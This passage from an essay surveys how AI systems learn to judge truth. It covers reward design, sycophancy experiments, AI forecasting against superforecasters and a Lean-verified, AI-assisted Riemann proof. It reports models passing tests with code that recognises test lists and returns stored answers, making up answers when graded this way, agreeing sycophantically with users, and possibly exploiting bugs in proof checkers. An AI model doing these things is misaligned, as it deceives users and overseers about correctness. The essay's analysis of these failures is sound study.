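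People still write the tests. If none of the thousand test lists contains the same number twice, code that drops repeated numbers passes every time. A model might even pass with code that recognises the test lists and returns stored answers. To remove such errors, developers need more varied tests that the model cannot see in advance.

The marking can also reward guessing. Inspecting Intelligence describes the usual scheme, in which "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. A blind guess among four possible answers is right a quarter of the time, so guessing scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. OpenAI's model o3 made up answers to 33 per cent of factual questions about people, against 16 per cent for its predecessor o1, and the essay attributes this to grading of that kind. If a right answer instead gained one point, a wrong one lost one and "I don't know" scored zero,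 answering would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above one half.

A more speculative worry is that this training narrows the range of ideas a model produces. In some experiments, models trained this way did better with one attempt at a problem, but versions without it solved more problems when allowed many attempts. Other groups report that longer and better-controlled training widens the range of problems a model can solve. Inspecting Intelligence suggests that companies compare versions saved at different stages of training, since an earlier one might be better at philosophy than the final one.

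### Searching and reading at the time of answering

A model with web access can use information that it did not learn in training. One trained on the textbooks of 1955 could read Tjio and Levan's 1956 paper and answer that humans have 46 chromosomes. It could also find twenty textbooks that give the number as 48 and treat them as twenty separate pieces of evidence, although most of them repeat the same few counts.

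Reading a document does not usually change a model, so no reward corrects the model as it reads, and how it uses the document depends on earlier training. Quattrociocchi and colleagues therefore doubt that search cures the underlying problem. They think it makes a model more convincing without making it know more. Search engines used to return documents for the reader to judge, whereas a chatbot gives a finished answer. Still, if a model reports where a claim came from, readers and other programs can check it. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that cheap AI labour could let a watchdog organisation examine a billion claims. This would help most if the checker traced each claim to the original measurement instead of counting how many pages repeat it.

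The user is also a source of error at this stage. Many assistants keep a profile of the user or a record of past conversations and add it to each new question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how this affects 14 models, none of them among the strongest available in late 2026. They wrote 3,298 messages in the voices of invented people, each meant to get the model to agree with a claim that was false, disputed or unverifiable. Without a profile, the best model wrongly agreed 0.18 per cent of the time and the worst 47.88 per cent.

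A one-paragraph profile of the person, placed just before their message, raised the models' rate of wrong agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long technical conversation slightly lowered the rate. Even without a profile, the models wrongly agreed with 34.2 per cent of messages from people who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14 per cent from people who seemed open to it. The people were invented, so these figures show how models react to such information, not how often real users receive bad answers.

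A model's answer can also depend on how the user words the question. *SyPS* (2026) describes tests that put the same social situation to models in several ways. Some models affirmed the user however the question was put, while others changed their judgement when the user sounded distressed or asked for reassurance. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, found in six models that sycophancy grew as users stated their view more firmly. Telling a model not to be sycophantic helped only moderately and sometimes backfired. Having it work out what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero, and the models still responded to real evidence. That remedy deals with errors that come from the user, so it would not have helped the model of 1955, which would have answered 48 whatever the user suggested.

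### Why AI may improve fastest where feedback is cheap

If a program can grade the answers, developers can train a model on millions of attempts without passing on human raters' mistakes. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* draws the lesson "If you can measure it, you can automate it" from an earlier advance in image recognition, which depended on a huge collection of hand-labelled photographs.

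Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, draws a more worrying conclusion in comments on Forethought's article about how AI could help or harm people's efforts to work out what is true and on the essay about AI advisers. He argues that today's training methods learn much less from each example than a person does and make up for it by using far more examples, which is possible only where data or feedback is plentiful. AI can therefore become superhuman at games, mathematics and code while it lags in philosophy, long-term strategy and softer sciences such as economics.

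Dai places persuasion among the skills that get fast feedback. It may take decades to settle whether an argument is sound, but only seconds to see whether it pleased a reader. A system could thus become very good at convincing people about subjects on which it reasons poorly. Inspecting Intelligence reports Dai's fear that such systems would not just fail to help philosophy but could throw it off course with large amounts of plausible, mediocre argument.

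As evidence, Dai says he cannot trust an AI to tell him whether the conclusions of a paper from an unfamiliar field are reasonable. He sees almost no improvement in this, while AI's mathematics and coding improve rapidly. That is one person's experience, and it is hard to measure. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer something closer to a test. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see "a growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. These were their first results, and they plan to repeat the exercise as models improve. Reviewers also reject many papers by people, so a rejection is weaker evidence of how far behind the agents are than a failed test would be.

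Models can also improve in subjects where they lag. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, ranks current models' philosophical answers above those of most undergraduates and below those of doctoral students. If that is right, models have gained considerable skill in a subject with almost no automatic grading, presumably from human writing and from raters.

### Whether a training signal exists for fuzzy questions

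Shulman is more hopeful than Dai. He observes that some people forecast better than others, which suggests that there is something to know. It also suggests a way to train models. If a track record can reveal a person's skill, developers can score a model's predictions too and reward whatever improves its score. For example, they could train a model on text up to the end of 2021 and grade its predictions about 2022.

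Some judgements that look like matters of taste can be scored in a similar way. For example, an article can mislead even if every statement in it is true. To test for this, Shulman suggests picking questions with known answers, such as how much wheat Iowa produced according to government statistics, and checking whether the article would lead readers to wrong answers.

Such signals are plentiful in some areas and scarce in others. Shulman points out that 100 million people's romantic lives are largely independent of one another, so a model could learn a great deal from predicting them. Wars and recessions are few and interconnected. Grading a model on its predictions about quantum mechanics also reveals part of the answer to a later question about nuclear weapons, so the later question is no longer a fair test. The formula for correlated judges gives a rough estimate of the loss. A million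 questions whose outcomes had an average correlation of 0.01 would be worth about 100 independent ones. This supports much of Dai's point about long-term strategy, where the most important questions have the fewest independent examples.

One hope is that good reasoning carries over from one subject to another. Bentham's Bulldog develops Shulman's proposal to test rules of reasoning on questions with known answers. Developers would train several AIs that reason differently, some giving more weight to intuition and others to simplicity. They would see which did best in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask those AIs the philosophical questions. Evolution is an encouraging precedent, because it selected people for reproduction and they ended up able to do philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog gives perhaps 60 per cent odds that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers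 to important moral questions.

He accepts that the plan could fail if moral questions need the right starting intuitions, which success in physics would not test. A reader of his post on Forethought's site replied that, besides checking track records, developers could also ask whether the principles an AI follows are plausible in themselves. That would help, but it brings back human judgement, along with any errors people share about which principles are plausible.

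Bentham's Bulldog's other plan is for philosophers to grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, then for the best of those AIs to grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if judges can recognise better philosophy than they can produce, and another reader saw no reason to assume they can. If the judges share a blind spot, each generation may inherit it, as the model in the earlier example inherited its raters' 30 per cent. Inspecting Intelligence similarly objects that training against an AI judge pulls a model towards whatever the judge already believes.

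Forecasts are harder to check than code but easier to check than philosophy. Nobody can grade a prediction on the day a model makes it, but the outcome eventually shows whether it was right, regardless of what any rater hoped. Inspecting Intelligence expects forecasting to be the easiest of these open-ended skills to improve, partly because developers can compare a model's stated confidence with how often it was right and correct the difference.

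## How the work passes to machines: the case of forecasting

Forecasting is a good place to watch the handover, because people and machines can answer the same questions and events later show who was closer. The work can pass to machines in five stages:

1. Machines assist. People make the forecasts and use AI to find and sort information.
2. Machines match the best people.
3. Adding a person stops helping, because the machine's forecast is more accurate alone than after someone has adjusted it.
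4. People stop practising and checking.
5. Machines choose the questions.

Accuracy is only one reason forecasting passes to machines. Machines are cheap and fast even while they are less accurate than people. Competition is another reason, since a fund that waits a week for its analysts may trade after its rivals. Shulman expects avoiding blame to become a reason later, once officials are safer following a trusted system than overruling it. The stages need not come in order, and the shift can be further along for some kinds of question than for others.

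### How to score a forecast

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' predictions about politics and the economy and checking which came true. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the specialists did barely better than chance. Tetlock later found a small group of people who forecast consistently well and called them superforecasters.

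The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Suppose someone gives a 90 per cent chance that a bill will pass, 30 per cent that a strike will go ahead and 60 per cent that a minister will resign. The bill passes, and the other two events do not happen. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.36, so the Brier score is 0.46/3, or about 0.15. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

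The score rewards honesty. If an event has a true chance p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when q = p. The second term, p(1 − p), remains even then, and is 0.21 for an event with a 70 per cent chance. The best forecast therefore matches how often things happen, whereas the best prediction in the training of language models matched how often people write something.

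### From assistant to equal

Forecasters already rely on AI for research. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a post on the newsletter Telling the Future, describes the AI company Preseen's agent reading Amharic election results in Ethiopian government files and watching Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. The post's author is a professional forecaster who works with Preseen. *Programming Prescience* (2026) cites an earlier finding that people forecast as well with AI help as without it, and possibly better.

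The main test of whether machines can forecast by themselves is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president. Its questions are about events that have not happened yet, so, as Epoch AI points out, the answers cannot have been in any model's training data. Half the questions come from databases of figures such as share prices. The other half come from forecasting sites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events. A bet that pays $1 if the event happens and sells for 36 cents implies a 36 per cent chance.

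In October 2025 superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. A few months later the gap was 0.017. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds estimated that this gap equalled about a year of progress and projected parity for November 2026, give or take most of a year. The Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity sooner, in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, was so close to the superforecasters that chance alone would produce a gap of that size about 41 per cent of the time. It was also the first AI to rank above them on the market questions.

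By autumn the benchmark had switched to an index on which always answering 50 per cent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Harford reports scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best AI, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a more direct contest. Ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots, answer the same questions, and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the bots did worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the whole series:

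| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two gaps are too small to distinguish from chance. Individual professionals still do well. In the summer, four of the ten beat every bot, down from the nine Metaculus counted in the spring.

Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup, open to anyone. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times, Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million. But the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and one season's ranking on a few dozen questions depends a good deal on luck.

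### What parity on ForecastBench means

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has a financial interest in the answer, disputes the July announcement. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single session in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, although research on superforecasting found that teams do better. The AI systems have answered different questions since, and ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty to compare the two sets of scores.

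The Forecasting Research Institute concedes much of this. It listed the ageing comparison among its caveats, wrote that the results fit parity better than an AI lead, and promised a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. The comparison is also partly unfair to the models. A reader of the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that the human figure is the median of a crowd, which usually beats any one of its members, while the model forecasts alone. That objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

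Good Judgment's more serious charge is that models can score well by copying the market's price, which adds no new information. Forecasters see that price on the market questions, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's own team as finding that GPT-4.5 gave exactly the same number on 26 of 122 questions.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) measured how much forecasters improve on the market price they were shown. Of 527 forecasters with enough settled market questions, 442 did significantly worse than that price. None did demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for the few that would look impressive by luck in 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Each shows a real edge over the price when tested alone, which Dominus considers fair because other people had singled them out beforehand.

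ForecastBench also runs some plain models twice, once with the market price and once without it. Without the price they scored 51.5 on the index, hardly better than answering 50 per cent every time. With it they scored 68.1, but repeating the price would have scored 70.9. Much of the skill that general models show on these questions therefore comes from the bettors who set the price. If those bettors share a bias about an election, a system that starts from their price will start with the same bias.

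Some AI traders do beat the markets. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Traders can pick the few bets where the price looks wrong, whereas ForecastBench scores every answer. The press also doesn't report on the traders who lost money, but a profit that large is hard to explain by luck.

### When adding a person stops helping

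The clearest evidence for the third stage comes from business. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared AI and human forecasts of how much money 30 technology projects would raise on Kickstarter, a site where the public pays for new products in advance. The fundraising was still open, so nobody knew the results. Each AI model read anonymous summaries and judged which project in every pair would raise more. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers each judged some of the same comparisons. Three investors with business degrees ranked all 30 projects on paper, while being filmed and without using the internet.

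The researchers compared each ranking with the money actually raised, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one unrelated to the actual order. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. The three investors ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and the managers together got 0.19. Combining the best model with the best investor gave 0.67, worse than the model alone. Csaszar and colleagues call this an "augmentation trap", in which a person added as a final check puts back errors that the model had avoided.

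Averaging forecasts usually helps, but averaging a person's forecast with a model's can make it worse than the model's alone if the person gets too much weight. Suppose the model's errors have a variance of 1, the person's have a variance of 4, and the two are independent. An equal average has a variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, which is worse than the model alone. Giving the person only a fifth of the weight lowers the variance to 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, which is better than the model alone, so the person's forecast does add useful information. If the person's variance were 99, the best weight would be one hundredth, and the gain would be 1 per cent. Few organisations would pay someone for that.

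The study tested only simple ways of merging rankings, so it leaves open whether an investor who argued with the model would have improved its ranking. Thirty projects is a small sample, and the gap between the best model and the best investor could just about be chance. Although the managers' ranking was poor overall, its top five projects raised 85 per cent as much as the five that raised the most, compared with 50 per cent for the best investor's top five.

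Human judgement still adds something to AI forecasts of public events, through market prices. When the forecast from Cassi's system differs sharply from the market price, the system prompts a model to reconsider. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved the system's Brier score by almost 0.01. That was more than half the gap between the system and the superforecasters at the time.

### Long horizons, conditions and causes

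The tests so far mostly cover a few months. Metaculus Cup questions, for example, run for about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check.

Forecasting a game avoids the wait for real events. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gave models a report on a game of Freeciv, in which rival civilisations grow and fight, and asked what would happen later. The average Brier score of nine models, where lower is better, rose from 0.205 for thirty turns ahead to 0.264 for 210 turns ahead. Answering 50 per cent to every question would have scored 0.25, so at long range these models, from 2025, did worse than that on average. Real politics may be easier or harder to predict than Freeciv.

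Ministers also need to know what would happen if they acted, and forecasts of that are harder to test. A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens. Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to a November 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The institute's experts expected gradual improvement but still placed AIs below superforecasters.

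Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer the minister's question about whether the new tax would reduce jobs. A government may raise taxes because the economy is already failing, so job losses could be likely after a tax rise even if the tax doesn't cause them. To isolate the tax's effect, a forecaster has to hold the other circumstances fixed. Ten circumstances that can each go either way produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person but manageable for a machine. It is hard to check whether machines do this well, because no one can see what would have happened without the tax.

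Because a game can be run twice, Lee and colleagues could copy a saved game, change one civilisation's government to a republic, play on and score forecasts about the changed world. In one test, adding an empty condition to the question barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's error, which was 0.165 against 0.169 without it. With the real change, the error rose to 0.360. The researchers regard this as a demonstration rather than a full test, but Shulman's advisers would spend much of their time on such questions, for example which party's policies would leave a voter better off.

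Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it did. Good forecasters will sometimes see a 5 per cent event happen, but repeated misses in the same direction look more like a shared bias, perhaps because forecasters usually start from how often such things happened in the past, which works badly in a field that keeps speeding up.

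### How much room there is above the best people

Kapoor and Narayanan think trained people are already close to the limit of forecasting accuracy. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think most of the error in the best forecasters' Brier scores is p(1 − p), the part nobody can remove.

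That part is less fixed than it looks in the formula, because p depends on what a forecaster could know. If a minister has already decided to resign, the resignation is nearly certain, and someone who pieces together the signs can honestly say 90 per cent where others say 50. So the dispute is about how much useful information goes unused.

*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, argues both sides of the question in its title. A 2010 study co-written by the economist and computer scientist Daniel Reeves found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6 per cent on sports results and film takings. Perhaps the simple models had already captured nearly everything that could be predicted. Alexander replies that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues work hard to keep matches even. On Metaculus,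 where the questions are mostly about geopolitics, professional forecasters' Brier scores are better than that of someone who always says 50 per cent by about 0.13, compared with 0.04 for the markets in the sports study.

Alexander thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that AI will go well beyond the best human forecasters. He estimates how far by looking at past jumps in skill, including the one from human to machine chess. If a market stands at 50 per cent on an event that will happen, he roughly calculates that an ideal AI's forecast would average between 54 and 62 per cent. He finds that exciting, but thinks it probably matters less than getting decision-makers to consult forecasts at all.

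If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, machines could still remove a lot of human error, since most decisions rest on the judgement of people far less accurate than superforecasters. But passing the work to a machine as skilled as the best forecasters would not remove the errors those forecasters share.

### Who checks, and who picks the questions

A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether respiratory infections in America would halve by 2040. In five minutes, for $8, it estimated a 7 per cent chance and listed 212 sources. A rival system estimated 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave a range of 5 to 10. Reading the sources for two minutes each would have taken Alexander seven hours. Anyone who buys forecasts at this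 price will soon stop checking most of them.

Hedge funds are the first to buy AI forecasts because they can quickly turn a better forecast into money, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Mantic, a forecasting startup, has also worked for the British government. Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes Autocast, a new Metaculus tool that lets the public request forecasts on almost anything.

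People have not yet stopped forecasting. Metaculus still puts its professionals up against the bots each season, and Good Judgment keeps people involved in all its client work. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for using superforecasters and AI together. But FutureSearch's co-founder says that the company's own superforecaster knows he is "not secure in his job". Harford worries about what is lost when people skip the work, since planning for possible futures makes experts and decision-makers think together. Tetlock and others found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. A government that buys forecasts instead of making them gets neither benefit, and its staff may also lose the skill.

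Toby Shevlane, Mantic's co-founder, says the most advanced systems now write their own questions about the future and then assign probabilities to the answers. Good Judgment found AI poor at writing questions in its trials. It relied on data that did not exist, wrote ambiguous rules for deciding the outcome and missed the political context. Those flaws may well fade. The choice of questions matters because a forecast only helps with a danger that somebody thought to ask about, and in early 2019 few people were asking about a new coronavirus.

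### Contested public questions

Forecasting has therefore reached the second stage on questions that are resolved within months. It has probably reached the third on some narrow tasks with standard information, such as ranking Kickstarter projects. Machines are further behind on public controversies, such as whether immigration or a tax has done a country good. An election result shows which forecasts were right, but these questions involve causes, values and effects over decades, and no machine has a track record on them.

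Some contested questions do get settled, so human and AI forecasts of them can be usefully compared. Bright Line Watch, which has surveyed experts on American democracy since 2017, now publishes AI forecasts alongside theirs. Its experts have tended to be too pessimistic, and Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) corrects their answers for this shared bias. Ahead of the 2026 midterms, Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* reported that the experts' corrected forecasts and those from Metaculus gave a low probability that two or more losers of close races for governor or senator would refuse to concede. The AI forecasts gave this a higher probability. The record of AI forecasts on such questions is too short to show whether they need a correction, or what it should be.

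People must also be willing to accept the machines' answers. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely America and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, a cause his own movement had just funded. They put the chance at 1 per cent and 2.2 per cent. He decided that such systems were probably not good at this kind of question, and admitted that he had rejected them the first time they challenged his view of the world. He may have been right, given how badly forecasters have done on AI. Until machines have a record on similar questions, neither he nor his critics can tell whether he was showing good judgement or being stubborn.

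## Results that are proved but that no person understands

Unlike a forecast, a mathematical proof can be checked as soon as it exists, and a program can now check proofs far too long for any person to read. In November 2026, such checking gave mathematicians a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the best-known open problem in their subject, before anyone could explain why the hypothesis is true.

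### What the hypothesis claims

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, have no divisors except 1 and themselves. They turn up irregularly, but they thin out at a steady rate, and mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many lie below any given number. For one million it gives about 78,628. The true count is 78,498, so the estimate is 130 too high. The Riemann hypothesis amounts to a claim that such errors stay small however far one counts. In one exact version, the error for any number x above 2,657 is less than

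√x · ln x / 8π

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a million, that allows an error of about 550.

In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which begins as the sum 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … and extends to values of s for which the sum has no finite value. Here s is a complex number, with a real and an imaginary part. The function's nontrivial zeros, which are certain points where it equals zero, determine the errors in the estimate of how many primes there are below a given number. Riemann proposed that these zeros all have a real part of exactly 1/2, which puts them on a single line. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) mentions a database of more than 103 billion of them, all on the line. Most mathematicians therefore expected the hypothesis to be true, but there are infinitely many zeros, and a single one off the line would have refuted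 it.

### Who found the proof

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked on the Riemann hypothesis from 6 October to 16 November 2026 with an internal version of Claude, the company's language model. On 20 November he posted a four-page note and a proof written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. The code also proves a generalised version, which covers a wider family of functions. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

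Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of mathematical transformations. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and warned in a footnote that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense".

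At fifty lines to a page, the code would fill about 350,000 pages and take 95 years to read at ten pages a day. Alpöge's note also mentioned a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, a figure that many news reports repeated. He said three days later that it was a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Hypothèse de Riemann* (2026).

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that accepts an argument only if every step follows from a definition, an earlier result or one of a few basic assumptions called axioms. A very small proof shows how this works. Lean builds the whole numbers by starting at 0 and repeatedly adding 1, and it defines addition by two rules:

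1. n + 0 = n
2. n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1

The proof that 2 + 2 = 4 starts by writing the second 2 as 1 + 1. Rule 2 turns 2 + (1 + 1) into (2 + 1) + 1. Rule 2 also turns 2 + 1 into (2 + 0) + 1, and rule 1 turns 2 + 0 into 2. So 2 + 1 is the number after 2, which is 3, and 2 + 2 is the number after 3, which is 4. A program can check this proof without any idea of what numbers are for, because it only compares each step with the rules. If a proof replaced 2 + 0 with 3, that step would match neither rule and the program would reject it.

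A small piece of code in Lean, called the kernel, makes these comparisons. The rest of the system is much larger and helps people write proofs, for example by filling in tedious steps. A mistake there does little harm, because the kernel still checks the result. The kernel is also small enough for other programmers to write their own versions. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another written in a different programming language.

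Claude's accepted proofs can be reliable even though Claude can be unreliable, because a checker rejects the invalid ones. Suppose a model writes 10,000 candidate proofs and only one in a thousand is valid. A perfect checker accepts about ten and rejects the rest, so the accepted proofs contain no errors. This holds even if the model keeps making the same mistake, or learned it from a mistake that every textbook shares. The checker rejects every proof that contains the mistake, whereas a thousand judges with a shared bias would agree on a wrong answer.

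Proof checkers can have bugs, and these matter more when fewer of the generated proofs are valid. If a checker wrongly passes one invalid proof in a million and one candidate proof in a thousand is valid, about one accepted proof in a thousand is wrong. If only one candidate in a million is valid, about half the accepted proofs are wrong. Adding a second checker with the same failure rate but unrelated bugs would let through only one invalid proof in a trillion, so almost none of the accepted proofs would be wrong. But the second checker would not catch these errors if its programmers had copied the first checker's mistake.

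A model may also find a bug in Lean by accident, or learn to look for one. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of Lean's manual, therefore puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same category as deliberate attempts to deceive. For both, it recommends building the proof in an isolated part of the computer, then checking an exported copy with outside kernels.

### How a correct proof can prove the wrong statement

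Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in the file, but not that this statement is the one people had in mind. The lecturers on an MIT course (2026) call the possible mismatch "specification risk" and leave it to humans.

For example, twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Mathematicians have long conjectured that there are infinitely many of them. A correct way to write the conjecture is:

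*For every number n, there is a number p such that p is greater than n, p is prime and p + 2 is prime.*

A careless translator might write this instead:

*For every number n, there is a number p such that, if p is greater than n and p is prime, then p + 2 is prime.*

The second statement has a one-line proof: let p be 4. Since 4 is not prime, the condition after "if" is false, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. The proof works for every n but has nothing to do with twin primes. Lean and every other kernel would accept it because it contains no mistake. Only someone who reads the statement and knows what it should mean can find the problem.

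Definitions can mislead in the same way. Lean's basic whole numbers have no negatives, so 3 minus 5 is 0, and a reader who assumes ordinary subtraction will misread a theorem about them. The manual therefore advises anyone in doubt to check the definitions behind a statement as well as the statement itself.

A proof could also hide its conclusion among its assumptions. Lean users can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and carry on. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture given shortly before Alpöge's announcement, used the Riemann hypothesis as its example of a statement still waiting for a proof. Hidden assumptions are easy to catch, because Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, including any "sorry" in an earlier result it depends on.

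### Certification within a day

On 21 November, the day after Alpöge's announcement, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of formal mathematics, announced "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit that develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed their statement. The full text, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reproduces, sets out four tests:

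1. The statement is correct. Mathlib already contained the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in number theory and in Lean had vetted the wording.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves the right statement. Volunteers put Mathlib's wording in a separate file, and two independent tools found that it matched Alpöge's theorem exactly.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several others accepted the exported copy, which no malicious code in the original could affect.

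The first and third tests guard against the twin-prime kind of mistake. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the formal statement more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit this proof. Two of the kernels have also been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound, which deals with the worry that all the kernels might share a flaw in Lean's logic.

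Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of further checks. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a computer with no network connection exactly rebuilt the exported proof, which is 61.5 billion bytes long. One outside kernel accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and another in a little over three minutes.

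### How far people have got with understanding it

People immediately began to shorten and explain the proof, mostly with the help of AI. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published two shorter versions in Lean. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes both versions and several accounts in ordinary mathematical language, and McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) lists others.

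| Version | Length | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude, in Lean | 17.4 million lines | nothing |
| Sernau and colleagues, easier to read | about 300,000 lines | nothing |
| Sernau and colleagues, compact | about 76,000 lines | nothing |
| Michael Rubinstein's exposition | 265 pages | proofs of several intermediate results |
| Jimmie Adriazola's account | 73 pages | steps that it names and takes on trust |
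| Olga Holtz's note | 6 pages | the hardest part |

The compact version would take a person about five months to read, at the same ten pages a day. No one had to understand the proof to shorten it, because the checkers would have caught any cut that broke the argument. The original length is therefore weak evidence of how deep the argument is. Alpöge said that his code was "full of garbage". According to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, OpenAI had published a 49-page proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis in October, and the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said a few weeks later that he could give the argument in half a page.

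Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, published her note, which ChatGPT helped to write, on 2 December. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) explains the idea. She defines a weighted sum over certain primes and proves that, if it never grows faster than a particular limit, the Riemann hypothesis must be true, because a single zero off the line would make the sum swing up past the limit. A specialist can follow this part and see why it works. To establish that the sum does stay within the limit, Holtz relies on the Lean proof, which uses Claude's chain of transformations. People cannot yet explain why that result holds.

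### A readable attempt that failed

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University announced another claimed proof, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. It was in ordinary mathematical language and ran to about 940 pages. A specialist could read it in about three months and argue with Masullo about any step.

About ninety volunteers and their coding agents translated the draft into Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole claim rested on one step equivalent to the hypothesis. Vakil had announced it as an unfinished draft, so the errors were no scandal, and an author can try to fill a gap in an argument that people can read. Still, the version that turned out to be a proof was the one nobody could read. Human referees might have taken years to establish either result.

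### Whether a proof must give insight

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be something people can share, follow and learn from. In other sciences, people mostly have to trust other people's measurements. Anyone with enough training can, in principle, work through a proof and see for themselves why the result is true. Someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because Lean accepted the code is deferring to a report. A traditional proof also contains ideas that other mathematicians can use elsewhere.

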